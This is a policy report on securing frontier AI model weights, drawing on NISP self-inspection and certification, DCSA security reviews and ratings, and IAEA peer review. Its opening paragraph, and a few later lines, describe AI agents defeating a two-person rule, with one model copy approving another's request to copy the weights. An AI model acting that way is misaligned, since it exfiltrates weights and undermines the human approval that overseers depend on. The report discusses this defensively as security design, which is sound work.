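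Agents can also quietly defeat the two-person rule. If one agent asks to copy the weights and a second copy of the same model approves the request, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second. A person should give the second approval, and should see the command itself instead of the agent's summary. An inspector could start by requesting a list of every agent account that can reach the weights, with the name of the employee responsible for each. Any account without a responsible employee should lose its access that day.

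## Self-inspection and certification by a senior official

Accounts and permissions change constantly between government inspections, so the NISP also requires each cleared contractor to carry out a formal self-inspection at least once a year. The contractor's senior management official (SMO) must certify to DCSA in writing that it has done so. A similar duty for AI developers would cost little to introduce, but its value would depend on exactly what the official had to sign.

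### What the rule requires

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the self-inspection must cover the company's classified work, its classified information and computer systems, its insider threat programme and the general condition of its security. If employees write new documents based on classified sources, the company must also check a sample of their classification decisions. The company then writes a formal report on what it inspected, what it found and how it resolved any problems. It keeps the report until DCSA finishes its next security review.

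Each year the SMO certifies four things:

- The company has carried out a self-inspection.
- The other key managers have been briefed on the results.
- The company has taken appropriate corrective action.
- Management fully supports the security programme.

DCSA can check the inspection and the briefing against dated records. Whether corrective action was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and an SMO would probably certify that management supports security even if that support were weak. The SMO does not have to certify that the classified information is safe or that the company complies with the NISPOM. An SMO could sign all four statements in good faith after a superficial inspection that missed an unlocked safe.

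Federal agencies must send a yearly summary of their self-inspection findings to the office that oversees classification, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A contractor only has to keep its report for DCSA to read later. The notice that added the NISPOM to the Code of Federal Regulations put the number of cleared contractor entities under DCSA at about 12,500. That is more than two and a half times the number of reviews that GAO counted for fiscal year 2025. At that rate, two or three years could easily pass before anyone outside the contractor reads a report.

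### Accountability that the SMO cannot delegate

The SMO is usually the chief executive or majority owner. The regulation requires this person to ensure the company maintains a system of security controls, and to appoint the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat programme in writing. The SMO must also stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and consider classified threat reports when making decisions. The security officer can direct the daily work, but the SMO must remain accountable for the facility "without delegating that accountability to a subordinate manager".

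Self-inspection predates this wording. The *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2013) quotes a rule that left the interval between inspections to "risk management principles" and only suggests that companies might share their results with the government. By 2016 contractors had to write a formal report, as *NISPOM Change 2 Guidance and Self-Inspections For NISP Contractors* (2016) shows, and a senior official had to certify the self-inspection every year.

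The NISPOM became a federal regulation in February 2021, and contractors had six months to comply. The government's notice said the new text "clarifies" the SMO's responsibilities, while DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* calls them "additional". *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a 2022 article by the law firm Blank Rome, explains that an SMO could previously hand responsibility for the security programme to another employee. The firm also said DCSA was signalling that it would hold SMOs accountable.

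The change was probably smaller than it sounds, because contractors had already promised in their security agreements to follow the manual. Its main effect was to make one named person answerable for doing so. Fort Meade Alliance's *FMA March 2024 Personnel Physical Security Trends Briefing* (2024) describes an annual certificate in which the SMO acknowledges these duties, which makes it harder for the SMO to claim later not to have known about them.

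This part of the rule would suit an AI developer. A chief executive who had to stay informed about the weights would need to know where the copies were and who could move them. The chief executive could also delay a product launch for security work, which a security officer usually can't do.

### How a self-inspection works

DCSA's *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021) contains 234 yes-or-no questions, most of them tied to a paragraph of the regulation. The company first ticks the statements that describe its business, such as that it has classified subcontracts, to determine which checklists it needs. Every cleared company answers 88 of the questions. Companies that store classified information answer another 74, and the remaining 72 cover special cases such as classified computer systems and international work.

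The facility security officer normally conducts the self-inspection. The officer starts by rereading DCSA's last review, the security instructions in each contract, and the company's website and recent press releases. A DCSA counterintelligence agent can advise on current threats. The officer then meets senior managers, schedules interviews and announces the inspection to staff. The announcement helps staff prepare, but it also gives careless employees time to correct lapses before the inspection.

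During the inspection, the officer compares the checklist answers with documents and with what people do. The handbook suggests interviewing managers and IT staff, as well as the receptionist and mail room staff. It recommends open questions, such as who else has access to a particular safe. It also recommends asking employees to demonstrate a task, because someone may recite the correct procedure but not follow it.

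One question is whether two people took part in every transfer of files between certain classified systems and other media. The officer might pick ten transfers from the log, check each for two names, and then watch an employee carry out a transfer. If one record had only one name, the officer would answer "No", and the handbook's electronic form would convert that answer into a finding. The company would correct the problem and record how it did so. The officer would report the results to managers and staff, and the company would enter the SMO's certification in DCSA's computer system.

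If someone changes an answer on the form from "No" to "Yes", the next update deletes the finding unless the company has marked it as closed. A company that relied on the form alone could lose the evidence that a fault ever existed. A regulator adapting the form for AI developers should make it keep every earlier answer.

Many of the handbook's questions would work for model weights with little rewriting, such as whether users have only the permissions they need and whether someone analyses the audit logs every week. Another question is whether a copier used for classified documents has a memory. For an AI developer, the equivalent question would cover backups and temporary storage, where part of a model may remain after a job has finished.

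### What a false certificate risks

An older model letter, *Self-Inspection Certification*, addressed to DCSA's predecessor, warned the SMO that a wilful false statement to the government is a felony. It cites section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which carries up to five years in prison. The letter was stronger than the current rule in one respect, because the SMO also certified the answers in an attached checklist. But the SMO certified them only "to the best of my knowledge", so an executive whose staff had hidden a problem could sign honestly. The SMO's present duty to remain fully informed makes ignorance a less convincing excuse.

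The False Claims Act is easier to use against a company. It lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or a false statement that supports one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers.

The Justice Department has repeatedly used this law against contractors over their cybersecurity. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million in 2025. The same year, an affiliate of the Georgia Institute of Technology paid $875,000,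 without admitting liability, to settle allegations that included reporting a score for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.

Both cases concerned unclassified defence information. Prosecutors have not charged an SMO over a false self-inspection certificate in any well-known case. That is not evidence that all the certificates are true, since DCSA can respond to a false one through the company's rating or clearance without publicity.

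The Department of Defense now also uses executive signatures to certify the protection of unclassified information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the department's certification programme, CMMC, which the department began in 2020 and simplified in 2024. Under CMMC, a senior executive must affirm the company's compliance every year, according to ISI Defense's *CMMC Self Attestation What Defense Contractors Need to Know*, a guide from a firm that sells security services to contractors. Officials check these records before awarding a contract, so a false affirmation can lead directly to a payment the company should not have received.

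A developer guarding its own weights might receive no government money, in which case the False Claims Act would not apply. Section 1001 would cover a certificate sent to a federal agency, but prosecutors would have to prove that the executive lied deliberately. A law on securing weights would therefore need its own civil penalty for reckless statements, and preferably a reward for whistleblowers, who may be the only people who know a certificate is false.

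### What a signature proves

A signed certification proves who stated what, and when. If an inspector later finds that nobody carried out the self-inspection, the chief executive who signed it can't blame a misunderstanding in the security department. Someone who has to sign is also more likely to ask awkward questions first.

The certification is much weaker evidence that the statement is true, because the SMO rarely does the checking. Chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and can go to prison for lying. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges that included false certification, although all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. These different outcomes show why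 a regulator should not rely on criminal law alone.

The security officer is inspecting a programme that he or she runs, and DCSA may read about every fault the officer reports. DCSA considers self-inspection when it rates a facility, which rewards thorough inspections but also those that only look thorough. In Britain, Sellafield's operator gave assurances about computer security checks that it had not done.

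Separating the roles would help, but the NISP does not always require it. One employee may hold several security posts, and in a cleared company of one, the same person can inspect the company, write the report and certify the result. This may be tolerable for a consultant with one classified contract, but a frontier model developer has enough staff to use inspectors who do not report to the head of security.

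### A certificate for model weights

A useful certificate would contain statements that an inspector could prove false. One version might read:

> I am the chief executive of [developer]. For the year ending [date], and for every model on the attached list, I certify that:
>
> 1. Between [dates], [names] searched our systems and those of our cloud providers for copies of the weights. The attached inventory includes every full or partial copy they found.
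> 2. No person or AI agent could copy the weights without a second person's approval, except through the accounts listed.
> 3. [Names] simulated [number] thefts without warning the security team. The team stopped [number] of them before one per cent of the weights had left our control.
> 4. I have attached a list of every fault found, with a deadline and a responsible manager for each one not yet corrected.
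> 5. On [date] I questioned the people who did this work without their managers present. They have read this certificate, and I have attached all their objections.

An inspector could disprove the claim about approvals by finding one unlisted account that can copy the file on its own. The thefts must be documented with dates and logs, which the inspector could compare with network records. The inspectors' right to attach objections would make it harder for managers to soften bad news before it reaches the chief executive, and harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance.

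The developer's lawyers would probably want to add "to the best of my knowledge" throughout. That would be reasonable for the approvals, since nobody can be certain of having found every route to a file on a large network. The law could hold the company responsible for any error in that part, with a modest penalty if the error was honest, and punish the executive only for lying or ignoring warnings. The executive should not need this protection for the dates, the number of thefts stopped or the meeting with the inspectors.

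The attachments would be valuable to a thief, so the developer should keep them on its premises for government inspectors to read. It could publish the rest, perhaps without the inspectors' names.

Existing AI laws require less precise statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's signatories set a security goal specifying which attackers they intend to stop, and describe their defences to the European Commission.

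| | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISP certificate | The SMO | Whether the company inspected itself, briefed managers and corrected faults | Up to five years in prison for a wilful lie |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Its security practices for unreleased weights, and whether it follows its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
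| EU AI Act and code | The company | Its security goal and defences | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to formal requests |
| Draft certificate | The chief executive | Copies found, accounts, simulated thefts and uncorrected faults | A civil penalty for the company, and personal liability for lying or ignoring warnings |

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code requires a named executive to certify that the defences passed a test. SB 53 also lets a developer write the framework the state will judge it against, so a vague promise is safer for the company than a precise one. A developer could still publish the draft certificate voluntarily. If the certificate were false, California's attorney general could probably act, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk,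 including voluntary statements.

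## The DCSA security review and its rating

In a recurring security review, DCSA checks a contractor's security programme, including its self-inspection, and rates the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Inspectors checking the security of model weights could copy much of what the reviewers do. The rating would need more changes, because it depends mainly on compliance and effort, and about 99 per cent of facilities are rated satisfactory or better.

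### Preparing for a review

An industrial security representative leads the review. This DCSA official also advises the company and receives its reports between reviews. Team size depends on the facility. One representative can review a small facility that stores no classified information in a day, according to GAO. A large facility takes longer, and if it has classified computers, an information system security professional may join the team to examine them.

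DCSA normally gives the company advance notice, though the NISPOM also allows unannounced visits, which are rare. Like announcing a self-inspection to staff, notice gives people time to prepare. A security officer can lock every safe the night before, but it is much harder to reconstruct six months of log checks that nobody did. At an AI developer, an administrator could remove an engineer's permission to copy the weights the day before the visit and restore it the day after. An inspector should ask for the history of permissions from before the notice, as well as the current list.

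The representative prepares by reading the findings of the last review, the company's self-inspection report and its classified contracts. The company's reports of suspicious contacts and security violations are also useful. If an engineer reported that a stranger at a trade fair had asked about a classified sensor, the reviewers know to interview the engineer and examine the sensor project.

### Following classified work through the facility

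Under the method that DCSA introduced in September 2021, reviewers go through a company's processes with its staff, following each classified contract's deliverables over their whole life. If a contractor designs a radar component, for example, the reviewers might start with the person who receives the classified specifications. They would then see where the company stores the specifications, who can open them on a computer, how engineers copy them and how the finished design reaches the customer. At each step they would interview the people who do the work and compare their answers with the records.

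Reviewers who worked through a checklist one topic at a time could miss a weakness between two departments. For example, the engineers may assume the shipping department checks the recipient's clearance, while the shipping department assumes the engineers already have. A reviewer who follows one document through both departments has a good chance of noticing that neither department checks.

This is the part of the review most worth copying for model weights. An inspector could follow one model from its training run until the developer deletes it. Training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not ruin weeks of work. Engineers may move some checkpoints to other machines for testing, convert the finished weights to a smaller format and send them to the data centres that serve customers. At every step, the inspector would ask who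 or what could copy the file, what record that would leave and who would check it. Old checkpoints deserve particular attention because staff may have forgotten them, and those from late in training have nearly all of the finished model's abilities.

Reviewers also discuss how a foreign intelligence service might approach the company and judge whether it has measures to stop this. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, they check that the company has fully corrected the vulnerabilities found in earlier reviews and advise it on how to improve.

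DCSA must authorise each classified system before the company uses it, and the company submits documents describing the system's security controls. During the review, the computer specialist can therefore check that these controls are in place and still work, for example by comparing the user accounts with the list of people who need access. AI developers change their systems so often that an inspector of model weights would have to spend more time finding out what is in place.

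DCSA remotely reviews some facilities that keep no classified material or classified computers on site. An inspector could also examine an AI developer's logs and permissions remotely. But an inspector on a video call sees only what the company chooses to show, so they would be unlikely to find an unlisted server.

The visit ends with an exit briefing, where the reviewers tell managers what they found and what the company has to correct. DCSA also records on a scorecard which rating criteria the company met, so the company can see where it missed points.

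### Critical, serious, isolated and systemic vulnerabilities

In DCSA's usage, a vulnerability is non-compliance with the NISPOM that someone could exploit to reach classified information. If nobody could exploit the lapse, as with a minor error on a form, the reviewers record an administrative finding instead. They describe each vulnerability by how much danger it creates and whether it is part of a wider problem:

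- **Critical:** classified information is in imminent danger of loss or compromise, or the company has already lost or exposed it.
- **Serious:** classified information is at risk, but the danger is less immediate.
- **Isolated:** the lapse is a single occurrence in a process that otherwise works.
- **Systemic:** the lapse results from a defect in the security programme, for example because a required process does not exist or staff routinely ignore it.

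An open safe full of secret documents in a public corridor would be critical. If a company once gave an engineer access to classified files before the required briefing, the lapse would probably be serious and isolated. If the company could not tell which employees had attended the briefing, the same lapse would be systemic.

A facility is in general conformity if the reviewers find no critical vulnerabilities, systemic vulnerabilities or serious security issues. Serious security issues are wider problems that threaten the company's clearance, such as unaddressed foreign control.

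### How the score works

DCSA has used its current scoring system since 1 October 2024. According to DCSA's *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024), every facility in general conformity starts with 100 points and gains more for each of 20 criteria it meets, with no partial credit.

| Category | Number of criteria | Points for each | Most a facility can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISPOM effectiveness | 5 | 5 | 25 |
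| Management support | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Security awareness | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Security community (cooperation with other companies and the government) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A total score of 100 to 130 is satisfactory, 131 to 150 is commendable, and 151 to 160 is superior. A facility in general conformity would be rated satisfactory even if it met none of the criteria.

Serious, isolated vulnerabilities do not reduce the score directly, but a facility with more than its allowed number cannot score above 130. The allowed number is zero for a facility that stores no classified information, one for a facility that stores it but has no classified computer systems, and two for a facility with such systems.

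A facility with classified computer systems that meets nine of the ten five-point criteria and eight of the ten one-point criteria would score 100 + (9 × 5) + (8 × 1) = 153, which is superior. If the reviewers also found an unescorted visitor, a computer whose logs nobody had checked for a month and a document in the wrong safe, the facility would have three unrelated serious vulnerabilities, one more than its allowance. DCSA would then cap the score at 130, and the rating would drop past commendable to satisfactory. With only two of these vulnerabilities, the facility would have kept its score of 153.

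Now suppose the three vulnerabilities were a safe combination, a computer account and an entry badge that former employees could still use. The reviewers could reasonably conclude that the company had no effective process for removing departing employees' access. The vulnerabilities would count as systemic, and the facility would no longer be in general conformity. DCSA officials would then agree on a rating under Department of Defense policy, regardless of the points for the criteria. That rating would set the score: 90 for satisfactory, 70 for marginal or 50 for unsatisfactory.

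A lot therefore depends on whether the reviewer sees a pattern. A hurried reviewer might record three separate lapses where a more careful one would find a single broken process.

The cap does not affect a facility that would have scored 130 or less anyway, so a mediocre facility could have five serious vulnerabilities and the same score as if it had none, provided the reviewers judged each one to be isolated. The larger allowance for complicated sites is fair to the companies, since a site with safes and networks has more to get wrong than an office with neither. But it makes less sense as a defence against thieves, who may need only one weakness and have more to steal at the complicated site. A regulator of model weights should not allow any serious vulnerabilities on a route to the weights.

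### What reviewers found in fiscal year 2025

GAO counted 1,032 vulnerabilities that were still open in September 2025, towards the end of the fiscal year.

| Subject | Open vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Deciding who may have access to classified information | 162 | 15.7% |
| Required reports, such as those on suspicious contacts | 137 | 13.3% |
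| Computer security | 111 | 10.8% |
| All other subjects | 187 | 18.1% |

The last row covers ten smaller categories, including the safeguarding of classified information and the management of subcontractors.

DCSA keeps a separate count of security violations, which are incidents that could reasonably have led to the loss or compromise of classified information. It counted 815 that were open at some point in the year, most of them reported by contractors. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, nearly 60 per cent were data spills, in which classified information gets onto an unclassified system. Another 11.5 per cent involved improper storage.

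Most of the violations involved computers, but only about one in nine of the open vulnerabilities concerned computer security. Better training might have prevented many of the spills, since an employee can cause one by attaching the wrong file to an email. But a reviewer can also check a training record much more easily than find a flaw in a network. Inspectors of model weights would also be tempted to concentrate on what is easy to check, and missing a network flaw would matter more, because a thief would most likely take the weights through a network.

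The count of violations also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If a spy copied a file without leaving a trace, neither count would include it.

### Why almost every facility passes

DCSA says that 99 per cent of facilities are in general conformity, and all of these are rated satisfactory or better. Some of the remaining 1 per cent may also be satisfactory, so at most about 1 per cent of reviews end in a marginal or unsatisfactory rating. At that rate, no more than about 46 of the 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025 would have ended in either rating.

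Contractors may really be good at following the rules. A company that depends on defence work has a strong reason to keep its clearance. By the time of the visit, it has received advice from DCSA, inspected itself for faults and usually been given notice. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because a facility can have several serious vulnerabilities and still be in general conformity.

DCSA's relationship with the companies may also make its reviewers lenient. DCSA calls the review "a collaborative effort", and its briefing on the new score quotes David Cattler, then its director, as saying "We are all on the same team." This attitude encourages companies to admit mistakes, so a contractor might report a spill that nobody else would have discovered. But it must be awkward for a representative to fail a security programme after years of advising the people who run it. A bad rating also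 makes more work for DCSA, which has to return for a further review. The figures also leave out the facilities that DCSA did not get round to reviewing.

The public evidence is not enough to tell how much each of these explanations matters. DCSA could find out more by sending a second team to a random sample of facilities without showing it the first team's findings. If the second team found many more vulnerabilities, the pass rate would reflect the reviewers' thoroughness more than the contractors' security.

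A customer learns little from knowing that a facility has passed its review. For example, if 50 of 1,000 facilities have a weakness that a foreign spy could use, and only ten of those 50 fail their reviews while every other facility passes, then 40 of the 990 that pass still have such a weakness. Knowing that a facility passed would lower the customer's estimate of the chance that it has such a weakness only from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent. The superior and commendable ratings could be more useful to the customer, but only if facilities with higher scores are harder to steal from.

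The first inspections of model weight security should produce much lower pass rates than DCSA reviews do. Outside assessments suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached RAND's fourth security level. If inspectors required that level and 99 per cent of developers passed in the first year, the inspections would probably be too easy.

### Whether a high score means strong defences

General conformity is mainly a measure of compliance with the NISPOM, while the 20 criteria mostly reward effort and good management. Under NISPOM effectiveness, a facility gains points if it:

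- promptly reports violations and corrects known faults in good time
- has security staff who fully perform their duties
- follows written procedures that cover all the rules relevant to its work
- carries out effective self-inspections
- continuously monitors threats, vulnerabilities and changes in its classified work.

These habits should make theft harder. A company that monitors changes is more likely to notice a new connection to a classified network, and the points for prompt reporting make it less tempting to hide a spill. But a facility can get the maximum score without anyone having tried to steal something from it. Two companies could both score 160 points even if a skilled attacker would need a year to get into one and only a weekend for the other.

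DCSA tested the scoring in early 2024 on data from 40 security reviews, fewer than 1 per cent of those it completes in a year. A trial like that can show whether criteria are confusing or scores are unexpected, but not whether facilities with high scores lose fewer secrets. DCSA does not appear to have published any evidence on this.

Contractors also helped to design the system. In 2021 DCSA replaced a numerical score with a "process-based rating" (DCSA, 2021), in which the weakest of the four categories determined the overall result. In May 2023 it began revising this rating with a working group from the programme's advisory committee, which has government and industry members. DCSA described the changes as "a direct response to industry feedback" and said they were not a response to systemic errors.

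Contractors had a reasonable complaint if, for example, a company with excellent defences got a lower rating because it did little with the wider security community. The new system fixes this by giving the community criteria only one point each, but it also lets strength in one important category make up for weakness in another. A facility could in principle meet none of the five criteria for NISPOM effectiveness, meet all the others and score 135, which is commendable, though a company that failed all five would probably have a systemic vulnerability. Even so, the old rule better reflected how attackers think, because they look for the weakest point.

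The new criteria are public, with guidance on how to meet each one, and companies can use DCSA's scoring spreadsheet in their self-inspections. Reviewers in different parts of the country should therefore reach more consistent results. But companies may work towards the points instead of looking for their own worst weaknesses, which is another reason for a regulator of model weights to keep its detailed attack scenarios secret.

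### Criteria for an AI developer

Most of DCSA's heavily weighted criteria would suit an AI developer if the regulator made them specific to model weights. The table shows how this might work.

| What DCSA rewards | Version for model weights |
|---|---|
| Prompt reporting and correction | The developer reports any unexplained copy or transfer of weights within 24 hours |
| Security staff who fully perform their duties | Security staff can suspend anyone's access to the weights, including a senior researcher's, and have done so when necessary |
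| Written procedures that staff follow | The logs show no copying of weights except by the methods in the written procedures |
| Effective self-inspections | The developer searches for forgotten copies, stages its own mock thefts and corrects the faults by a deadline |
| Continuous monitoring | Someone examines every new route to the weights before it opens |
| Management support | The chief executive knows where the copies are, and has paid for security work or delayed a product when necessary |

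Continuous monitoring should earn the most points. A defence contractor may use the same classified network for years, but an AI developer may open a new data centre or give a new AI agent access to the weights between inspections. The criteria on security awareness are also useful, especially for the few people who can copy the weights and are therefore the most likely targets for foreign recruiters. An inspector could test them by staging a fake recruitment attempt and seeing whether they report it. Cooperation with the wider security community deserves few points, as in DCSA's system. Rival developers should warn each other about attacks, but a company could do this and still leave its own weights exposed.

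The regulator would also have to change what counts as critical. DCSA's definition requires that classified information be in imminent danger or already lost. For model weights, a route that could let one person or AI agent copy a whole model without a second approval should count as critical even if nobody has used it, because a single use would be enough to compromise the model.

Finally, a developer should fail the inspection if testers with the abilities described in the design basis threat (DBT) manage to take the weights, no matter how many points it earned elsewhere. That would be harsh on a well-managed company that overlooked one route to the weights, but the company could close the route and ask for another test.

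## IAEA guidance and international peer review of nuclear security

DCSA and ONR each inspect sites under one country's law. The IAEA's inspectors work internationally, but on safeguards, and they cannot fail a site for weak physical security. The agency can only advise on security, partly through visits by foreign experts who review how well a country follows its guidance. AI developers or governments could arrange similar reviews of weight security without a new law, but the reviewers could not force anyone to fix what they found.

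### Who does what

The division of labour comes from a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. When it opened for signature in 1980, it dealt mainly with material in international transport and with making nuclear theft a crime. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, a 2005 Amendment extended the Convention to material that a country uses, stores and moves within its own borders, covered sabotage of nuclear facilities and added twelve Fundamental Principles. The Amendment came into force only in May 2016, 11 years later, after enough countries had ratified it. If a treaty on model weights took as long, today's models would be obsolete well before it came into force.

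| Text | Does it bind states? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (1980) | Yes, those that have joined | Mainly international transport and criminal law |
| Amendment (2005) | Yes, those that have ratified it | Domestic use, storage and transport, sabotage, and the twelve principles |
| INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011) | No, unless a law or agreement adopts it | Detailed recommendations for regulators and operators |

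Under the amended Convention, the state makes the rules and designates a competent authority to apply them. That authority licenses and inspects sites, as ONR does in Britain, and the operator is mainly responsible for protecting its own material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats that responsibility for nuclear security rests "entirely" with each state. The treaty requires governments to apply its principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and nobody inspects them for compliance. Instead, the parties hold review conferences, with the next in April 2027, five years after the first.

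The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, which specialists call INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, do not bind states. However, the IAEA explains that "should" in its guidance indicates an international consensus that a measure, or an equivalent one, is necessary.

A US export regulation, available on FindLaw, requires countries that receive American nuclear exports to protect them at least as well as the IAEA's 2011 recommendations advise, so a government that wants American reactor fuel has a practical reason to follow guidance it could legally ignore. Lackner writes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that many agreements between governments refer to the recommendations, and that some commit the parties to every future revision.

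The same method could work for AI data centres abroad. The United States could license exports of advanced chips on condition that the buyer protects any weights on them to a published standard. This would give American officials some influence over sites they could not otherwise inspect, but it would not help with a developer's data centres in the United States.

### What the IAEA asks of a regulator

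The IAEA recommends that a competent authority have a clear legal status and be independent of the operators it regulates. The Convention's principles also call for the authority to have enough money, staff and legal power, and to be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. An official whose main job is to get reactors built may be reluctant to close one because of a security fault such as a broken alarm.

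One option in RAND's study of AI regulation would have difficulty passing this test because it would place the inspectors in the Department of Commerce, which also promotes exports of American AI. Congress could still put an inspectorate there, but it should give the inspectors their own budget and a head whom the export officials could not overrule.

The authority should inspect regularly to verify that operators obey the regulations and the conditions of their licences, and make sure they correct any faults. National law should provide sanctions for those that do not.

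Inspection of this kind mainly checks compliance, so the IAEA also recommends evaluating whether the defences work. It recommends that operators run performance tests and that the state ensure evaluations include exercises for the guards and response forces. For example, an inspector can confirm from the records that a company maintains its door sensors every month, while a performance test would have someone open the door at 3 a.m. and measure how long the guards take to arrive.

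The 2011 text does not specify whether a country should regulate through prescribed measures, required outcomes or a mixture. Lackner reports that many national regulators, especially in countries with advanced nuclear industries, claim to follow its spirit rather than its exact words. This flexibility helped governments with very different legal systems agree on the text, but it makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge.

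### How an IPPAS mission works

The IAEA's peer review of nuclear security, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), began in 1995 after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) set out the procedure, which usually takes nine to twelve months from the government's formal request to the final report.

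The government first chooses what the team will review. There are five modules:

1. the national system of laws and regulation
2. nuclear facilities
3. transport
4. other radioactive material, such as hospital radiation sources
5. information and computer security.

A country can therefore invite a review of its laws without including its computer security. The IAEA is also developing a sixth module, on accounting for nuclear material.

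The IAEA then selects a team leader and experts from other countries. The host sees their credentials in advance and must approve the final team. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an ONR inspector led an eight-member mission to Bangladesh, with experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States, and one IAEA employee. They visited Rooppur, a nuclear power station that a Russian state company was building. The Russian expert may have been fair, but a reviewer of weight security should not come from a company that built or supplies the system under review.

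About three or four months before the mission, the team leader and an IAEA official meet the hosts to agree on the sites, interviews and documents. The hosts should send the main laws and regulations, in English, at least a month ahead. They can also assess themselves first, using the same sample questions as the team.

The mission typically lasts ten working days. Team members read documents, interview officials and operators, and watch how staff apply the rules at one or more sites. The IAEA considers the interviews possibly the most important part and tells its experts not to turn them into interrogations. Each day, the team compares findings and decides what needs another look. If a regulator has described yearly inspections but a site manager remembers only one in three years, the team can ask both for the records while it is still in the country.

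The experts sort their findings into three groups:

- **Recommendation:** an improvement the country should make, which the team must justify from the Convention or the IAEA's most authoritative guidance.
- **Suggestion:** a useful addition or a better way of working, which the team may justify from more detailed IAEA guides or good practice elsewhere.
- **Good practice:** an outstanding arrangement that goes beyond international obligations and deserves copying.

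Reviewers would probably issue a recommendation if the law gave inspectors no power to enforce their findings, whereas advice to train inspectors more often might be only a suggestion. These labels depend largely on which text supports the advice, so they are a poor guide to urgency. The host cannot use them to identify which faults a thief could exploit immediately, as it could with DCSA's distinction between critical and serious vulnerabilities.

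The team discusses a working draft with its hosts, who can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording. It presents a fuller draft at an exit meeting, and the government then has four weeks to comment before the IAEA issues the final report. The IAEA keeps one copy, marks it highly confidential and will not show it to anyone else without the government's permission. The government decides whether to act on the advice.

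A country can request a follow-up mission, ideally within three to five years, to check whether its changes were adequate. Switzerland hosted a mission in 2018 and later invited a 12-day follow-up that covered all five modules (Nuclear Engineering International).

### What a mission cannot find out

The IAEA describes a peer review mission as "not a regulatory inspection" and warns that a team may have too little time or access to judge whether a site's defences are effective. The host may withhold its design basis threat and figures such as how long a barrier would delay an intruder, without which the team cannot calculate whether the guards would arrive in time. The team instead reviews how the operator and regulator make that calculation and recommends improvements to the method.

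Such a review is still useful. A team doesn't need to know how many attackers a site must be able to stop to discover that the operator has never tested its guards at night. Reviewers at an AI developer could likewise ask, without seeing the network map, who searches for forgotten copies of the weights, how often, and what happened to the last fault they found. But the developer should not present a favorable peer review as proof that its weights are safe.

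### How many countries take part

The first IPPAS missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) reports 74 missions in 46 states by October 2016, an average of 3.6 a year. The hosts included France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that the 100th mission was in Zambia in 2023 and that more than 60 countries have hosted at least one.

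The pace of IAEA missions has barely changed, with five completed in the year to June 2025. Nilsson and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a general system would need about 20 a year, half in the at least 56 countries with a nuclear programme and half in countries with only high-activity radioactive sources. At five a year, visiting 56 countries once each would take more than 11 years, even if no other country received a mission. There were also far too few qualified experts for a larger programme, and no system to certify those who took part.

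Demand for missions is also limited. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested one in the previous five years. The governments that ask may be unusually confident or keen to improve, so even if their results were public, they might not represent nuclear security worldwide.

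Most mission reports are not public. The IAEA usually announces that a mission took place and who led it, but not what the team found. By 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published results on their national systems of regulation. Nilsson and colleagues argue that other governments could do the same, since findings about laws and procedures are seldom secret, while details of a particular site often are. The IAEA also runs a database of more than 500 good practices from past missions. Only government-designated officials can use it, and it covers what countries did well, so it is much less useful for learning from their mistakes.

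The IAEA credits the missions with "tangible improvements" in security, which is plausible because host governments have gone to considerable trouble to get the advice. But the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many recommendations governments carried out or tell which improvements they would have made anyway.

### The revision of the 2011 recommendations

The IAEA and its member states began reviewing their main security texts in 2019 and decided in 2024 to revise four of them together, including INFCIRC/225. Experts met in Vienna in April and May 2025 to work on the revision. The committee that approves IAEA security guidance met in June 2025, and WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) on that meeting lists further drafting meetings for August and October. The committee tentatively scheduled its own meetings for June and November 2026.

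Once a draft is ready, every member state has 120 days to comment, and the committee must then approve a final text. Needing consensus among so many governments limits how ambitious the revision can be. Lackner describes the official plan as fairly modest and supports keeping it that way, because countries would adopt a short list of changes sooner than a long one. IAEA members have revised the recommendations only about once a decade.

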